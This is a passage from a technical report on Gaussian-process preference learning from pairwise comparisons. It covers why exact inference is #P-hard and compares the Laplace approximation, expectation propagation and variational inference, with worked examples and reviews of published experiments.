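*Approximate Counting of Linear Extensions in Practice* (Talvitie and Koivisto, 2024) describes this method and how much computation it takes. The computer stores the count for each subset of options so that it never repeats a count, and the work is at most proportional to n × 2ⁿ for n options. That is about a million steps for Alice's sixteen temperatures and about 10³² for 100 options. The best exact programs exploit the structure of the particular answers and often need far fewer steps, but they too become impractical at around 60 options.

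### What #P-complete means

Perhaps someone will find a much faster method. There is strong evidence against it, and it comes from complexity theory.

In that field, a method counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n³. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions about whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution is fast to check. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching questions about how many solutions exist. Our counting question is in #P because we can quickly check a ranking against Alice's answers.

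A problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in #P. Such a method could be used to count the ways to make any logical formula true. The count would show whether there is at least one way, so a fast method would prove P = NP. Nobody has ruled out P = NP, but few researchers expect it to be true.

Mathematicians call a complete ranking that agrees with a set of comparisons a linear extension. In *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*, Dittmer and Pak (2018) motivate counting them with the same situation as Alice's, in which we have partial information about someone's preferences and ask "what are the chances of other comparisons?" They credit Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler with proving in 1991 that the counting problem is #P-complete.

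Finding one linear extension is easy, since we can keep taking an option that no remaining option beats, but counting them all is hard. The proofs of this cannot simply match a formula's solutions one to one with rankings, because a formula may have no solutions, whereas consistent answers always allow at least one ranking. They use remainders instead. For each of many prime numbers, they construct a set of comparisons and divide the number of rankings it allows by that prime. The remainder determines the corresponding remainder for the number of solutions, and enough of these remainders together determine the number of solutions.

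One might hope that simple sets of answers would be easier. Dittmer and Pak proved that two natural restrictions do not help:

- **Height two.** No option both wins and loses, so the answers never form a chain x ≻ y ≻ z. The three answers in the example above have this property, because 19 and 20 only win while 15 and 21 only lose. Brightwell and Winkler had suspected that this case was hard, and it stayed open for 27 years.
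- **Dimension two.** Each option has two scores, and one option beats another exactly when it does at least as well on both. Someone who always prefers a flat that is both larger and cheaper, and says nothing about the other pairs, gives answers of this kind.

The evidence is easy to compute for some patterns of comparisons. For example, if each new option is compared only with the current favourite, every option loses at most once and the answers form a tree. If each option is assigned a number equal to one plus the number of options it has beaten, directly or through others, the evidence is 1 divided by the product of these numbers.

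### From rankings to Gaussian processes

The hardness result so far is about counting, with no noise and no kernel. A short derivation extends it to the model in this report.

We start with any consistent set of m answers about n options and give the options independent utilities with variance 1, so K is the identity matrix. A squared-exponential kernel can approximate this K as closely as we like if its length-scale is short enough compared with the gaps between options. We then use the probit likelihood with noise scale s = 1/(m × n!). This likelihood approaches the strict rule as s shrinks, and we need to know how quickly.

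Noise reverses the sign of a single utility difference with probability arctan(s/√2)/π, which is less than s/4. The chance that it reverses any of the m differences is therefore less than ms/4, or 1/(4 × n!), so the probit evidence differs from the noise-free evidence by less than this amount. If we multiply the probit evidence by n! and round to the nearest whole number, we get the number of rankings.

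It follows that anyone who could compute the probit evidence in polynomial time, to enough digits and for any W, K and s, could also count linear extensions in polynomial time. The evidence is at least as hard to compute as every problem in #P. (The term is #P-hard. "Complete" applies only to problems that are themselves in the class, and the evidence is not a count.)

Computing exact predictions is no easier than computing the evidence, because the evidence is the product of the probabilities of the answers, each given the ones before it. In the example with four temperatures, these probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and 5/8, and their product is 5/24. The noise-free counterpart of a posterior mean is an option's average position over all the consistent rankings, and computing it is also #P-complete.

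Unless P = NP, this worst-case result rules out a fast exact method that works for every set of answers and every kernel. The construction uses unrelated options and almost no noise, whereas real applications usually have related options and more noise. The result does not show that a smooth kernel with s = 1 is equally hard, though that question hardly matters for sixteen temperatures. It does explain why nobody has found a general formula that can be computed as quickly as the one for ratings.

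### What "intractable" leaves possible

The posterior for pairwise comparisons is well behaved because its logarithm is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. The integral of a well-behaved function can still be hard to compute exactly.

To see this, take one factor of the likelihood, Φ(u), where u is a utility difference divided by s. Let r(u) = φ(u)/Φ(u), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of log Φ(u) is r(u), and its second derivative is

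−r(u) × (u + r(u)).

This is negative as long as u + r(u) is positive. The average of a standard normal variable, given that it is below u, is −r(u). That average must itself be below u, so −r(u) < u and u + r(u) is positive. Since u is a linear function of the utilities f, each log factor is also concave in f. The log of the Gaussian prior is strictly concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. The same argument works for the logistic likelihood, where the second derivative is −p(1 − p) and p is the choice probability.

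The posterior therefore has exactly one peak, even if Alice contradicts herself, and a standard optimiser will find it from any starting point. This assumes that the kernel parameters are fixed. The evidence may have several peaks as a function of the length-scale.

Finding the posterior's peak does not tell us the whole posterior. Under the strict rule, the permitted utility functions form a cone with its tip at f = 0. The prior density is highest at that tip, so the posterior density is highest right next to a function that rates all options as equally good.

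Approximation is also much easier than exact counting. Dittmer and Pak note that randomised algorithms can estimate the number of linear extensions in polynomial time, to within any chosen percentage and with any chosen level of confidence. Similar guarantees exist for integrating log-concave functions, which covers correlated utilities and noisy answers. This is enough for most purposes. For example, an error of 1% in the evidence changes its logarithm by about 0.01, which is too small to matter when choosing a length-scale.

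A method that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time can still be slow. Talvitie and Koivisto find that, ignoring constant factors, one of the best guaranteed methods needs about 4 × 10¹¹ steps for 30 options and an error of 5%, while simple exact counting needs 3 × 10¹⁰. Their own programs combine the two approaches. These programs are not guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but they produce accurate estimates for several hundred options.

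We therefore cannot exactly compute the posterior mean and variance, the probabilities of future answers, or the evidence. Not having the exact evidence also affects the choice of kernel, because maximising the evidence means recomputing it for each length-scale we try.

Benavoli and colleagues deal with this by splitting the data into b random batches of 70 observations. They compute the evidence of each batch and use the inequality

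evidence of all the answers ≥ sum of the batch evidences − (b − 1).

For comparisons with a zero-mean prior, this cannot work as a bound. The first answer in any batch has probability 1/2, so no batch can have evidence above 1/2, and with two or more batches the right-hand side is never above zero. It can still be used as a score for comparing kernels, since it rises when the separate batches become more probable, but it doesn't measure how well the batches agree with one another.

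### "Closed form" and "intractable"

Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, describe exact inference as "analytically intractable". Preference learning with the probit likelihood is a special case of the same classification problem, but Benavoli and colleagues claim a closed-form posterior in the title of their paper, which seems to contradict this.

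The disagreement is partly historical, because the result about skew Gaussian processes came later, but it mostly depends on which functions we allow in a formula. Even Φ, the ordinary normal distribution function, can't be written in terms of powers, exponentials and logarithms. It is still accepted in closed forms because computers can evaluate it quickly. The skew Gaussian process is closed-form in the same sense if we also accept Φₘ, the m-dimensional version of Φ, but Φₘ gets harder to evaluate as m grows. Wu and Gardner likewise say that the generality of the unified skew-normal requires a function that is hard to compute in high dimensions.

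Benavoli and colleagues also state that inference takes time proportional to n³, the same as for ratings. That figure is for drawing random samples from the posterior, which doesn't require computing Φₘ. Averages over these samples are estimates.

The closed form is still an advance because it identifies the exact posterior, so we can measure approximations against it, and reduces sampling to a well-studied problem. But it does not remove the need to approximate. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial, the posterior for the probit model is exact once the kernel is fixed, but they choose the kernel's parameters with the Laplace approximation.

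## The Laplace approximation

The posterior over Alice's utilities has a single peak, and a standard optimiser can find it. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature at the peak. Chu and Ghahramani used it in 2005 to make Gaussian processes practical for comparisons. With this Gaussian, we can compute predictions and the evidence using formulas much like the ones for ratings.

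### Finding the peak

The peak is the set of utilities with the highest posterior density. If we take the logarithm of the posterior, drop the constants and reverse the sign, the peak becomes the minimum of

J(f) = −Σᵢ ln Φ((Wf)ᵢ/s) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

The sum has one penalty for each answer, which is close to zero if f puts the winner far above the loser and grows as the winner falls below the loser. The last term penalises utilities that are improbable under the prior, such as very large ones or, with a smooth kernel, ones that jump between neighbouring temperatures. Without this term there might be no minimum. If Alice never contradicted herself, we could multiply any f that fits her answers by ten and make the answers more probable.

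Chu and Ghahramani minimise J with Newton's method. At the current guess, we find the quadratic function with the same slope and curvature as J, then jump to its lowest point:

new f = f − (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹ g.

Here g is the gradient of J, K⁻¹ is the curvature that comes from the prior, and Λ is the curvature that comes from the answers. To build Λ, let u be the winner's utility minus the loser's, divided by s, and let r(u) = φ(u)/Φ(u) as before. Each answer has a weight

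λ = r(u) × (u + r(u)) / s².

We add λ to the diagonal entries of Λ for the winner and the loser, and subtract it from the two off-diagonal entries for that pair.

The weight measures how much we learn from an answer about the difference in utility. With s = 1, it is 0.64 if the current guess gives the two options equal utility, 0.11 if it puts the winner two units ahead, and 0.89 if it puts the winner two units behind. If Alice could report the difference directly, with the same noise, the weight would be 1 whatever she reported.

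At the peak the gradient is zero, which gives

f̂ = Kβ,

where f̂ is the peak and β has one entry per option. To get an option's entry, we add r(u)/s for every comparison it won and subtract r(u)/s for every comparison it lost. Since r(u) is large for upsets and almost zero for foregone conclusions, β is a tally of wins and losses weighted by surprise. Multiplying by K spreads the tally to similar options.

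### The Gaussian at the peak

Close to the peak, J is almost a quadratic function with curvature K⁻¹ + Λ, and the matching Gaussian has the inverse of that curvature as its covariance. The Laplace approximation is therefore

f | D ≈ N(f̂, (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹),

with Λ evaluated at the peak.

Take again the two unrelated options A and B, with prior variances of 1 and s = 1, and a person who prefers A. Starting from zero, Newton's method moves the utility of A to 0.351, then 0.382, then 0.383, where it stays. The utility of B is the same with a minus sign. The difference at the peak is 0.765, so the answer has a weight of 0.439, and

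K⁻¹ + Λ = [1.439, −0.439; −0.439, 1.439].

The inverse of this matrix has 0.766 on the diagonal and 0.234 off it. Each utility's variance has fallen from 1 to 0.766, and the two utilities are now positively correlated because we learned only about their difference, not their overall level. The difference has a variance of 1.065, so the probability that A wins again is Φ(0.765/√(1.065 + 1)), or 0.703.

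| After A wins once | Laplace | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility of A | 0.383 | 0.461 |
| Variance of the difference | 1.065 | 1.151 |
| Probability that A wins again | 0.703 | 0.732 |

After A wins once, the Laplace mean is 17% too close to zero and the variance is 7% too small. If A wins a second time, the approximate mean difference is 1.06 with a variance of 0.83, while the exact values are 1.26 and 0.94. If B wins the second time, the exact posterior is symmetric around zero, so the approximate mean is exactly right, and the approximate variance is 0.56 instead of 0.58.

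### Why the peak lies nearer zero than the mean

The exact posterior for the difference d has a long right tail. The tail raises the mean but does not move the peak, whose position depends only on the density nearby.

With a single answer, the posterior mean always lies to the right of the peak. In our example, the slope of the log posterior is r(d) − d/2, so d = 2r(d) at the peak. The slope averages to zero over the posterior, as it does for any smooth density that vanishes at both ends, so the mean of d equals twice the average of r(d). Because r is convex, steep on the left and flat on the right, its average is larger than its value at the mean of d. The mean is therefore larger than twice r at the mean, which makes d − 2r(d) positive there. Since d − 2r(d) increases with d and is zero at the peak, the mean must lie to the right of the peak.

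The size of the error depends on the noise. The next table repeats the calculation for three values of s, with the prior unchanged.

| Noise s | Difference at the peak | Exact mean difference | A wins again, Laplace | A wins again, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70.3% | 73.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.13 | 69.5% | 96.8% |

The Laplace approximation is almost perfect for an erratic person but poor for someone who hardly ever errs. In the second case, the posterior is close to the right half of a bell curve, with its peak near the left edge. A Gaussian centred at that peak and matched to its sharp curvature is too narrow to cover much of the region where the difference in utility probably lies. A single answer from such a person should make us almost certain of the next one, but the Laplace approximation gives it a probability of only 69.5%.

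### Fitting the kernel and the noise

The same quadratic gives an estimate of the evidence. If we replace J by its quadratic approximation, the integral that defines the evidence becomes a Gaussian one, and the result is

log evidence ≈ −J(f̂) − ½ log |I + KΛ|.

As in the formula for ratings, the first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises flexibility.

Chu and Ghahramani differentiate this expression with respect to the logarithms of the kernel and noise parameters, then use the gradient to find a maximum. Changing a parameter moves the peak of the posterior, so each step requires a new Newton search. They suggest trying several starting points and keeping the result with the highest evidence.

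The Laplace approximation can bias the choice of noise level s towards higher values. After one answer about two equally promising options, the exact evidence is ½ for every s, so the answer gives no information about how decisive the person is. The Laplace formula instead gives 0.500 for s = 3, 0.490 for s = 1 and 0.349 for s = 0.1, which favours s = 1 over s = 0.1 by a factor of 1.4. One answer is an extreme case, and the error need not build up at this rate over many answers, but it could make a person seem less decisive than they are.

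### New options and new pairs

For a temperature x that Alice has never compared, we use the vector k(x) of kernel values between x and the compared temperatures. The approximate posterior is

mean(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f̂ = k(x)ᵀβ

cov(x, x') = k(x, x') − k(x)ᵀ(K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹k(x').

The covariance formula is the same as for ratings, except that Λ⁻¹ replaces the noise matrix σ²I. But Λ has no inverse, because adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change any comparison. Programs therefore either compute (ΛK + I)⁻¹Λ, which equals (K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ whenever Λ⁻¹ exists, or add a tiny number to the diagonal of Λ.

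For a new pair, let v be the posterior variance of f(x) − f(y). Then

P(x ≻ y | D) ≈ Φ((mean(x) − mean(y)) / √(s² + v)).

Suppose Alice has said only that she prefers 19 degrees to 15, and that a = s = 1 and ℓ = 1.5. These formulas give a utility of 0.26 for 18 degrees, compared with the exact value of 0.31. They give a 66% probability that she prefers 20 degrees to 14, compared with the exact value of 68%.

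Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, worked out how errors of this kind arise. Let δ be the exact posterior mean minus the peak, with one entry for each compared option. If we knew the utilities f of the compared options, our best estimate for x would be k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f. This is linear in f, so the exact prediction comes from inserting the exact mean of f. The Laplace prediction inserts the peak instead, and therefore

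exact mean(x) − Laplace mean(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹δ.

Their lemma also gives this result for the slope and curvature of the predicted utility function, with k(x) replaced by its first or second derivatives. With one answer, δ is proportional to f̂, so every prediction is too close to zero by the same percentage, but with more answers the percentage error can vary between options.

The lemma is exact, but it doesn't bound the error by itself because δ is unknown unless someone computes the exact mean. It also covers only means, not variances. In practice, it helps identify which predictions to treat with suspicion. Menn and colleagues note that second derivatives are more sensitive to the length-scale and to the arrangement of the options, so a small δ may still produce a large error in the estimated curvature.

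They needed those derivatives for methods that search for a person's favourite option by moving uphill from a good starting point. On standard test functions with simulated answers, a method that used both slope and curvature consistently did better than one that used only slope, so the estimated curvature was accurate enough to help there. They trusted the covariances less, so they did not use a version of the method that relies on them.

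### What the method costs

Each Newton step solves a system of n linear equations, where n is the number of distinct options, and computing the evidence requires the determinant of an n × n matrix. Both take time proportional to n³. The number of comparisons, m, matters much less, because each comparison changes only four entries of Λ. For Alice's sixteen temperatures, n³ is 4,096, and a thousand more comparisons between the same temperatures would add little to the running time.

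Time and memory become a problem when there are many options. Doubling n multiplies the time by eight, and with 10,000 options the matrix K alone has 100 million entries, which take up 800 megabytes in double precision. The advantage over methods that work with pairs also depends on asking about the same options repeatedly. If every question contains two new options, n is 2m, and the time grows with the cube of the number of answers.

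Another reason planning the next question can be slow is that Λ depends on the answers. With ratings, we can work out in advance how much a question would reduce the uncertainty, but with comparisons we have to refit the model for each possible reply. Menn and colleagues timed one search that did this for every candidate question. On a 32-dimensional test function it took 15,556 seconds, while the same search with randomly chosen questions took 12 seconds.

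### The 2005 experiments

Chu and Ghahramani compared their method with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They trained it on two labelled examples per preference, one for each order of the pair. The data came from five standard regression problems in which every item has a measured value, such as the price of a house. The item with the higher value counted as preferred. They drew between 100 and 1,000 training pairs, tested on 20,000 others, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the average percentage of test pairs that each method got wrong. The last two columns are for Gaussian processes, first with a single length-scale and then with a separate one for each feature.

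| Dataset | Training pairs | Support vector machine | GP, one length-scale | GP, one per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Triazines | 300 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| MachineCpu | 500 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| BostonHouse | 700 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

With one length-scale, the Gaussian process had the lower error rate on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant for Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone. Separate length-scales clearly helped only on the housing data. They did slightly worse on Pyrimidines, perhaps because 27 length-scales are hard to set from only 100 comparisons.

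A further test used 201 medical documents that experts had graded as definitely, possibly or not relevant to a query. The researchers trained both methods on 100 to 1,000 pairs of documents with different grades. The two were about equally accurate. The support vector machine's running time rose roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2, so ten times as many pairs would take about 160 times as long. The Gaussian process's running time hardly changed, since there were never more than 201 documents.

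These results showed that the method was competitive and handled repeated comparisons with little computation. They are little evidence of how accurate the Laplace approximation itself is, because nobody computed the exact posterior for comparison. The tests also used comparisons derived from measured values instead of people's choices, so they didn't include the inconsistent answers a person might give.

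### Still the common default

Two decades later, standard software includes the algorithm with few changes. BoTorch, Meta's open-source library for Bayesian optimisation (searching for the best option in as few trials as possible), has a model called PairwiseGP. The documentation describes the model as a probit Gaussian process with a Laplace approximation and refers to the 2005 paper for the implementation. The program starts from each option's wins minus its losses, uses a general equation solver to find where the gradient of J is zero, and finishes with two Newton steps. A companion class computes the approximate evidence.

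By default, BoTorch fixes the noise on each option at 1, so s = √2, and learns the kernel's amplitude a. The permitted range lets a/s vary from 0.05 to 10. The upper end corresponds to the decisive person in the table above, for whom the approximation did worst after one answer. BoTorch's probit likelihood treats any difference of more than three noise units as exactly three, so no answer has a probability below about 1 in 740. This limits how far one accidental answer can shift the estimates. BoTorch also offers a logistic likelihood.

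Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, call the Laplace approximation standard for these models. They use it to learn how a simulated clinician weighs 13 outcomes of Parkinson's disease, and they re-estimate the kernel and noise parameters at every round of questions. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies the approximation to the settings of a wearable robot. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) applies it to the driving style of a self-driving car. In *LILO* (2025), a language model turns a person's written feedback into comparisons, and a pairwise Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation learns from them. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* also uses the approximation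 to match users with language models.

The Laplace approximation is the default largely because it is convenient. *DT-PBO* names expectation propagation and sampling as alternatives but keeps the Laplace approximation for its computational simplicity, even though it replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree. The tutorial *Learning an Objective Function through Interaction with a Human Chemist* also uses the approximation, but notes that a skew Gaussian process would be possible. The default is not universal, since Wu and Gardner list variational inference as another common choice and use it in their own experiments.

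Many of these applications also need only the order of the options, which the approximation may get right even when its utilities are too small. BoFire, a second software package that builds on BoTorch's model, has a tutorial called *Preference Learning with the Pairwise GP* in which a simulated expert makes 120 noisy comparisons among 40 designs. The fitted model then ranks 500 new designs. Its rank correlation with the true utility is 0.894, which means the model puts about 95% of pairs in the right order. Shrinking every utility by 17% would not change this correlation, so a test of ranking cannot show whether the model's probabilities are right.

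## Expectation propagation and variational inference

The Laplace approximation depends only on the posterior's peak and the curvature there. When the posterior is skewed, much of its probability lies away from the peak. Expectation propagation (EP) and variational inference also replace the posterior with a Gaussian, but choose that Gaussian by averaging over a range of plausible utilities.

### How expectation propagation works

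The exact posterior is proportional to the Gaussian prior times one likelihood factor for each comparison. For comparison i, the factor is Φ(dᵢ/s), where dᵢ is the winner's utility minus the loser's. EP replaces each factor with a Gaussian function of dᵢ, which makes the product Gaussian. We would get the same kind of factor if Alice had reported dᵢ as a number yᵢ, with Gaussian noise of variance Vᵢ. EP therefore turns each answer into an imaginary rating of the difference, and has to find a suitable yᵢ and Vᵢ.

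We start with the prior and no imaginary ratings, then repeat these steps for each answer:

1. Remove the answer's current Gaussian factor from the approximation. Under what is left, called the cavity distribution, dᵢ is Gaussian with some mean μ and variance v.
2. Multiply the cavity distribution by the true factor, Φ(dᵢ/s). The result is skewed, but it involves only one variable.
3. Work out the mean and variance of that skewed distribution.
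4. Choose the new Gaussian factor that gives dᵢ the same mean and variance.

Step 3 has exact formulas. Let z = μ/√(s² + v) and r = φ(z)/Φ(z). Then

new mean = μ + v × r / √(s² + v)

new variance = v − v² × r × (z + r) / (s² + v).

For step 4, we subtract the cavity's contribution:

1/V = 1/(new variance) − 1/v

y/V = (new mean)/(new variance) − μ/v.

Through the kernel, the change also affects the other options, and each estimated utility moves in proportion to its covariance with dᵢ, as it would after a real rating. *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien, 2011) explains that the calculation stays simple because each factor depends on only one linear combination of the unknowns, so no step needs an integral over more than one variable.

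Because each imaginary rating depends on the others, we go through the answers repeatedly until the factors stop changing. Updating the n × n covariance matrix after replacing one factor takes about n² steps, so a full pass over m answers takes about m × n² steps. More answers about the same options therefore add more computation than they do with the Laplace approximation.

### The two-option example

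In the earlier example, the options A and B are unrelated, each has a prior variance of 1, and s = 1. Before any answers, the difference d has mean 0 and variance 2. When the person picks A, the cavity distribution is just the prior, so z = 0 and r = 0.798. The formulas then give d a mean of 0.921 and a variance of 1.151. These values are exact because there is only one answer. The imaginary rating is a reported difference of 2.17 with a noise variance of 2.71.

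The probability that A wins again is Φ(0.921/√(1.151 + 1)) = 0.735. The exact value is 0.732, and the Laplace approximation gives 0.703. A small gap from the exact value remains because the prediction averages Φ(d) over the whole distribution of d, and its mean and variance do not determine its shape. The exact posterior has a long right tail, where very large values of d raise the mean but hardly raise the chance that A wins, because Φ(d) is already close to one. The Gaussian has no such tail, so it reaches the same mean with more probability at moderately large values of d, where Φ(d) is still rising.

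Now suppose A wins again. Adding a factor for the second answer gives a mean of 1.27 and a variance of 0.86. We then revise the first factor, which we chose before we had the second answer. After a few passes, the approximation settles at a mean of 1.26 and a variance of 0.91, while the exact values are 1.26 and 0.94. These passes remove more than half of the error in the variance. The approximation gives A an 81.8% chance of a third win, and the exact chance is 81.7%.

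EP also estimates the evidence. After one answer about two equally promising options, the estimate is exactly ½ at every noise level, so EP avoids the Laplace approximation's bias towards noisier settings in that case. After two wins for A, EP's estimate is 0.364, while the exact value is 0.366.

### Convergence, and a case where EP goes wrong

EP's updates are not guaranteed to converge. In *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) report that a stable solution always exists for Gaussian process classification, a result they credit to Thomas Minka, but a given update may not move the factors closer to it. They always saw EP converge with likelihoods whose logarithm is concave, including the probit and the logistic, but they knew of no proof that it must.

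Convergence does not guarantee accuracy either. Cunningham and colleagues used EP to calculate the probability that a Gaussian variable falls inside a region with flat sides. EP was highly accurate when the sides were parallel to the axes. With slanted sides, it was often accurate but could be "almost arbitrarily wrong". Comparisons under the strict rule produce slanted sides, because the boundary for each answer is the set of utilities with f(x) = f(y).

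This can happen when questions are repeated. Suppose a person never makes mistakes and answers the same question ten times. The last nine answers add nothing, so the exact variance of d stays at 36% of its prior value. EP gives each answer its own imaginary rating and treats the ten ratings as separate evidence, so it converges to a variance of only 16% of the prior value. The problem is milder with noise, because repeated answers then carry new information, as they did in the example with s = 1. It is mainly a concern when a person is decisive and their answers largely imply one another.

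### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces these local repairs with a single quantity to maximise. Let q(f) be any distribution over the utilities. We can write the log evidence as

log p(D) = log ∫ q(f) × [p(D | f) p(f) / q(f)] df,

which is the log of an average over q. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). This gives a lower bound on the log evidence:

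L(q) = Σᵢ E_q[log Φ(dᵢ/s)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is large if q gives high probability to utilities that make the answers probable. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it penalises q for differing from the prior.

The missing amount is also a divergence. Since p(D | f) p(f) equals p(D) times the posterior,

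log p(D) − L(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior).

The left-hand side contains the evidence, which we cannot compute, but it does not depend on q. We can therefore find the member of our chosen family closest to the posterior in this sense by maximising L(q), without computing the evidence.

Suppose q is Gaussian. Each comparison then adds a one-dimensional integral to the likelihood term, rather than an integral over all n utilities, because Φ(dᵢ/s) depends only on the difference dᵢ, which is Gaussian under q. The mean of dᵢ is the winner's mean minus the loser's, and its variance is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. A computer can evaluate the integral accurately as a weighted sum of a few values of log Φ. The divergence from the prior has a closed-form formula. The same approach works for the logistic likelihood, with the logistic curve in place of Φ.

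With a log-concave likelihood and a fixed kernel, the bound has a single maximum if we describe q by its mean and a triangular square root of its covariance. A standard optimiser can therefore raise the bound step by step, whereas EP may not converge.

Nickisch and Rasmussen also relate the variational solution to the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the log posterior, where the slope is zero, while the variational solution makes the average slope over q zero. Its covariance likewise depends on the curvature averaged over q instead of the curvature at the peak. In our example, this averaging moves the mean of d from 0.765 to 0.918.

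### Why variational inference understates uncertainty

KL(q ‖ posterior) averages over q, so it becomes very large if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none. It increases much less if q leaves out a region where the posterior has some probability. When a Gaussian cannot match the posterior's shape, the one that minimizes the divergence in this direction is therefore usually too narrow.

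The reverse divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), averages over the posterior and penalises q for having low density where the posterior has substantial mass. For a Gaussian q, log q is quadratic, so apart from a constant that doesn't involve q, the divergence depends on the posterior only through its mean and covariance, and the best q has the same mean and covariance. Finding these is the problem we started with, so we usually can't minimise the divergence directly. EP minimises it for one factor at a time, which is why step 4 matches a mean and a variance.

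The table compares the two methods after A wins once, for an ordinary person (s = 1) and a very decisive one (s = 0.1).

| | Exact | EP | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1: mean of d | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| s = 1: variance of d | 1.151 | 1.151 | 1.116 |
| s = 1: A wins again | 73.2% | 73.5% | 73.6% |
| s = 0.1: mean of d | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| s = 0.1: variance of d | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
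| s = 0.1: A wins again | 96.8% | 90.4% | 97.8% |

The variational variance is only 3% too small for the ordinary person, but less than half the exact value for the decisive person. The decisive person's answer almost rules out negative values of d, so the Gaussian must be narrow to put little probability on them.

The example of the decisive person also shows a weakness in EP. EP's mean and variance are exactly right, but a Gaussian with that mean and variance gives a 9% probability that B is the better option, when the exact probability is 2%. EP's prediction for the next answer is therefore less accurate than the variational one, even though EP summarizes the uncertainty better. No Gaussian can match the exact mean, variance and prediction together in this example.

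Setting the noise level s by maximising the bound can also make a person look less decisive than they are, as with the Laplace approximation. The exact evidence is ½ for both s = 1 and s = 0.1, but the bound's maximum corresponds to an evidence of 0.497 for s = 1 and only 0.387 for s = 0.1.

### Inducing points and mini-batches

Both methods, as described so far, need the full n × n covariance matrix, and the usual implementations take time proportional to n³. *Pseudo Inputs for Pairwise Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2012) identified this as the reason the pairwise probit model is restricted to small problems, and proposed a version that summarises the options with a smaller set of artificial ones. It tested this version on a toy problem and two real datasets, and reported pitfalls as well as gains.

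Such artificial options are now usually called inducing points. We pick M of them, with M much smaller than n, and let q describe only their utilities, u. The utility of a real option x then follows from the kernel:

mean(x) = k_M(x)ᵀ K_M⁻¹ × (mean of u),

where K_M holds the kernel values between the inducing points and k_M(x) those between x and the inducing points. The matrix to invert is now M × M, and the total work falls from order n³ to about n × M². With 10,000 options and 500 inducing points, that is 400 times less.

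The inducing points have to be close together compared with the kernel's length-scale. With Alice's kernel, six points placed every three degrees from 10 to 25 would account for about 74% of the prior variance at 17 degrees. The remaining 26% would stay however many questions Alice answered. Eight points placed every two degrees would account for 94%.

Even n × M² operations are too many if every update has to process all the data. The variational bound avoids this because its likelihood term is a sum over comparisons. We can draw a random mini-batch of b comparisons, add up their terms and multiply by m/b, which gives the right sum on average. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) derives a method of this kind in which each update takes time of order bM² + b²M + M³. The time per update doesn't depend on n or m, although a larger dataset may need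 more updates. To get simple update formulas, the method makes a further approximation, replacing the curve Φ with a straight line around the current estimate.

### Large applications

Simpson and Gurevych applied their method to a model that learns a crowd's shared utilities together with each member's deviations from them. In one dataset, 1,442 crowd workers judged which of two arguments from an online debate was more convincing. The dataset had 1,052 arguments, each described by 32,310 numerical features, and the model used 500 inducing points. The model was trained on about 16,400 comparisons and tested on arguments from one side of a debate that was left out of training. Its predictions matched the crowd's consensus on 79% of pairs, compared with 77% for a model with a single shared utility function. For individual workers' judgements, the figures were 72% and 71%.

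These gains from the more elaborate model are small, but we are mainly interested in the approximation. As M increased, accuracy levelled off while the running time kept growing rapidly. Smaller mini-batches did not reduce accuracy, but they needed more updates to converge. The researchers could also run the model without inducing points on preferences for ten kinds of sushi. Accuracy was 84% with or without inducing points when each person had 20 training comparisons, and 71% with them against 70% without when each person had only five. This was an easy test because it had so few kinds of sushi and only 100 people. On a larger version with 5,000 people, 100 kinds of sushi and 50,000 training comparisons, the model took 30 minutes on a 12-core server and reached 76% accuracy.

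The film recommender in Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial also used this approach, with 800 inducing points and mini-batches of about 5,100 for its 2.68 million comparisons. It predicted 90% of held-out preferences correctly.

The tutorial also applies the approach to tennis, with wins in place of preferences and player skill in place of utility. Skill could vary with the date, the playing surface and the type of tournament. The dataset had about 4,400 professional matches, and for each tournament the model trained only on earlier results. It picked the winner in 71.7% of the first-round matches tested at the 2024 Australian Open and 72.4% at the French Open. Bookmakers' favourites won equally often. This is a good result for a sparse approximation with fairly little data, since the model had no data on injuries or betting odds.

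Like tests of ranking, these accuracy figures do not tell us how close the approximate posterior was to the exact one.

### Which approximation is more accurate

Nickisch and Rasmussen systematically compared the Laplace approximation, EP, two kinds of variational inference and some simpler methods, though for classification. They tested the methods with both probit and logistic likelihoods. For reference, they used long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods that approach the exact answer if run for long enough. They judged each method on its predictions and its estimate of the evidence.

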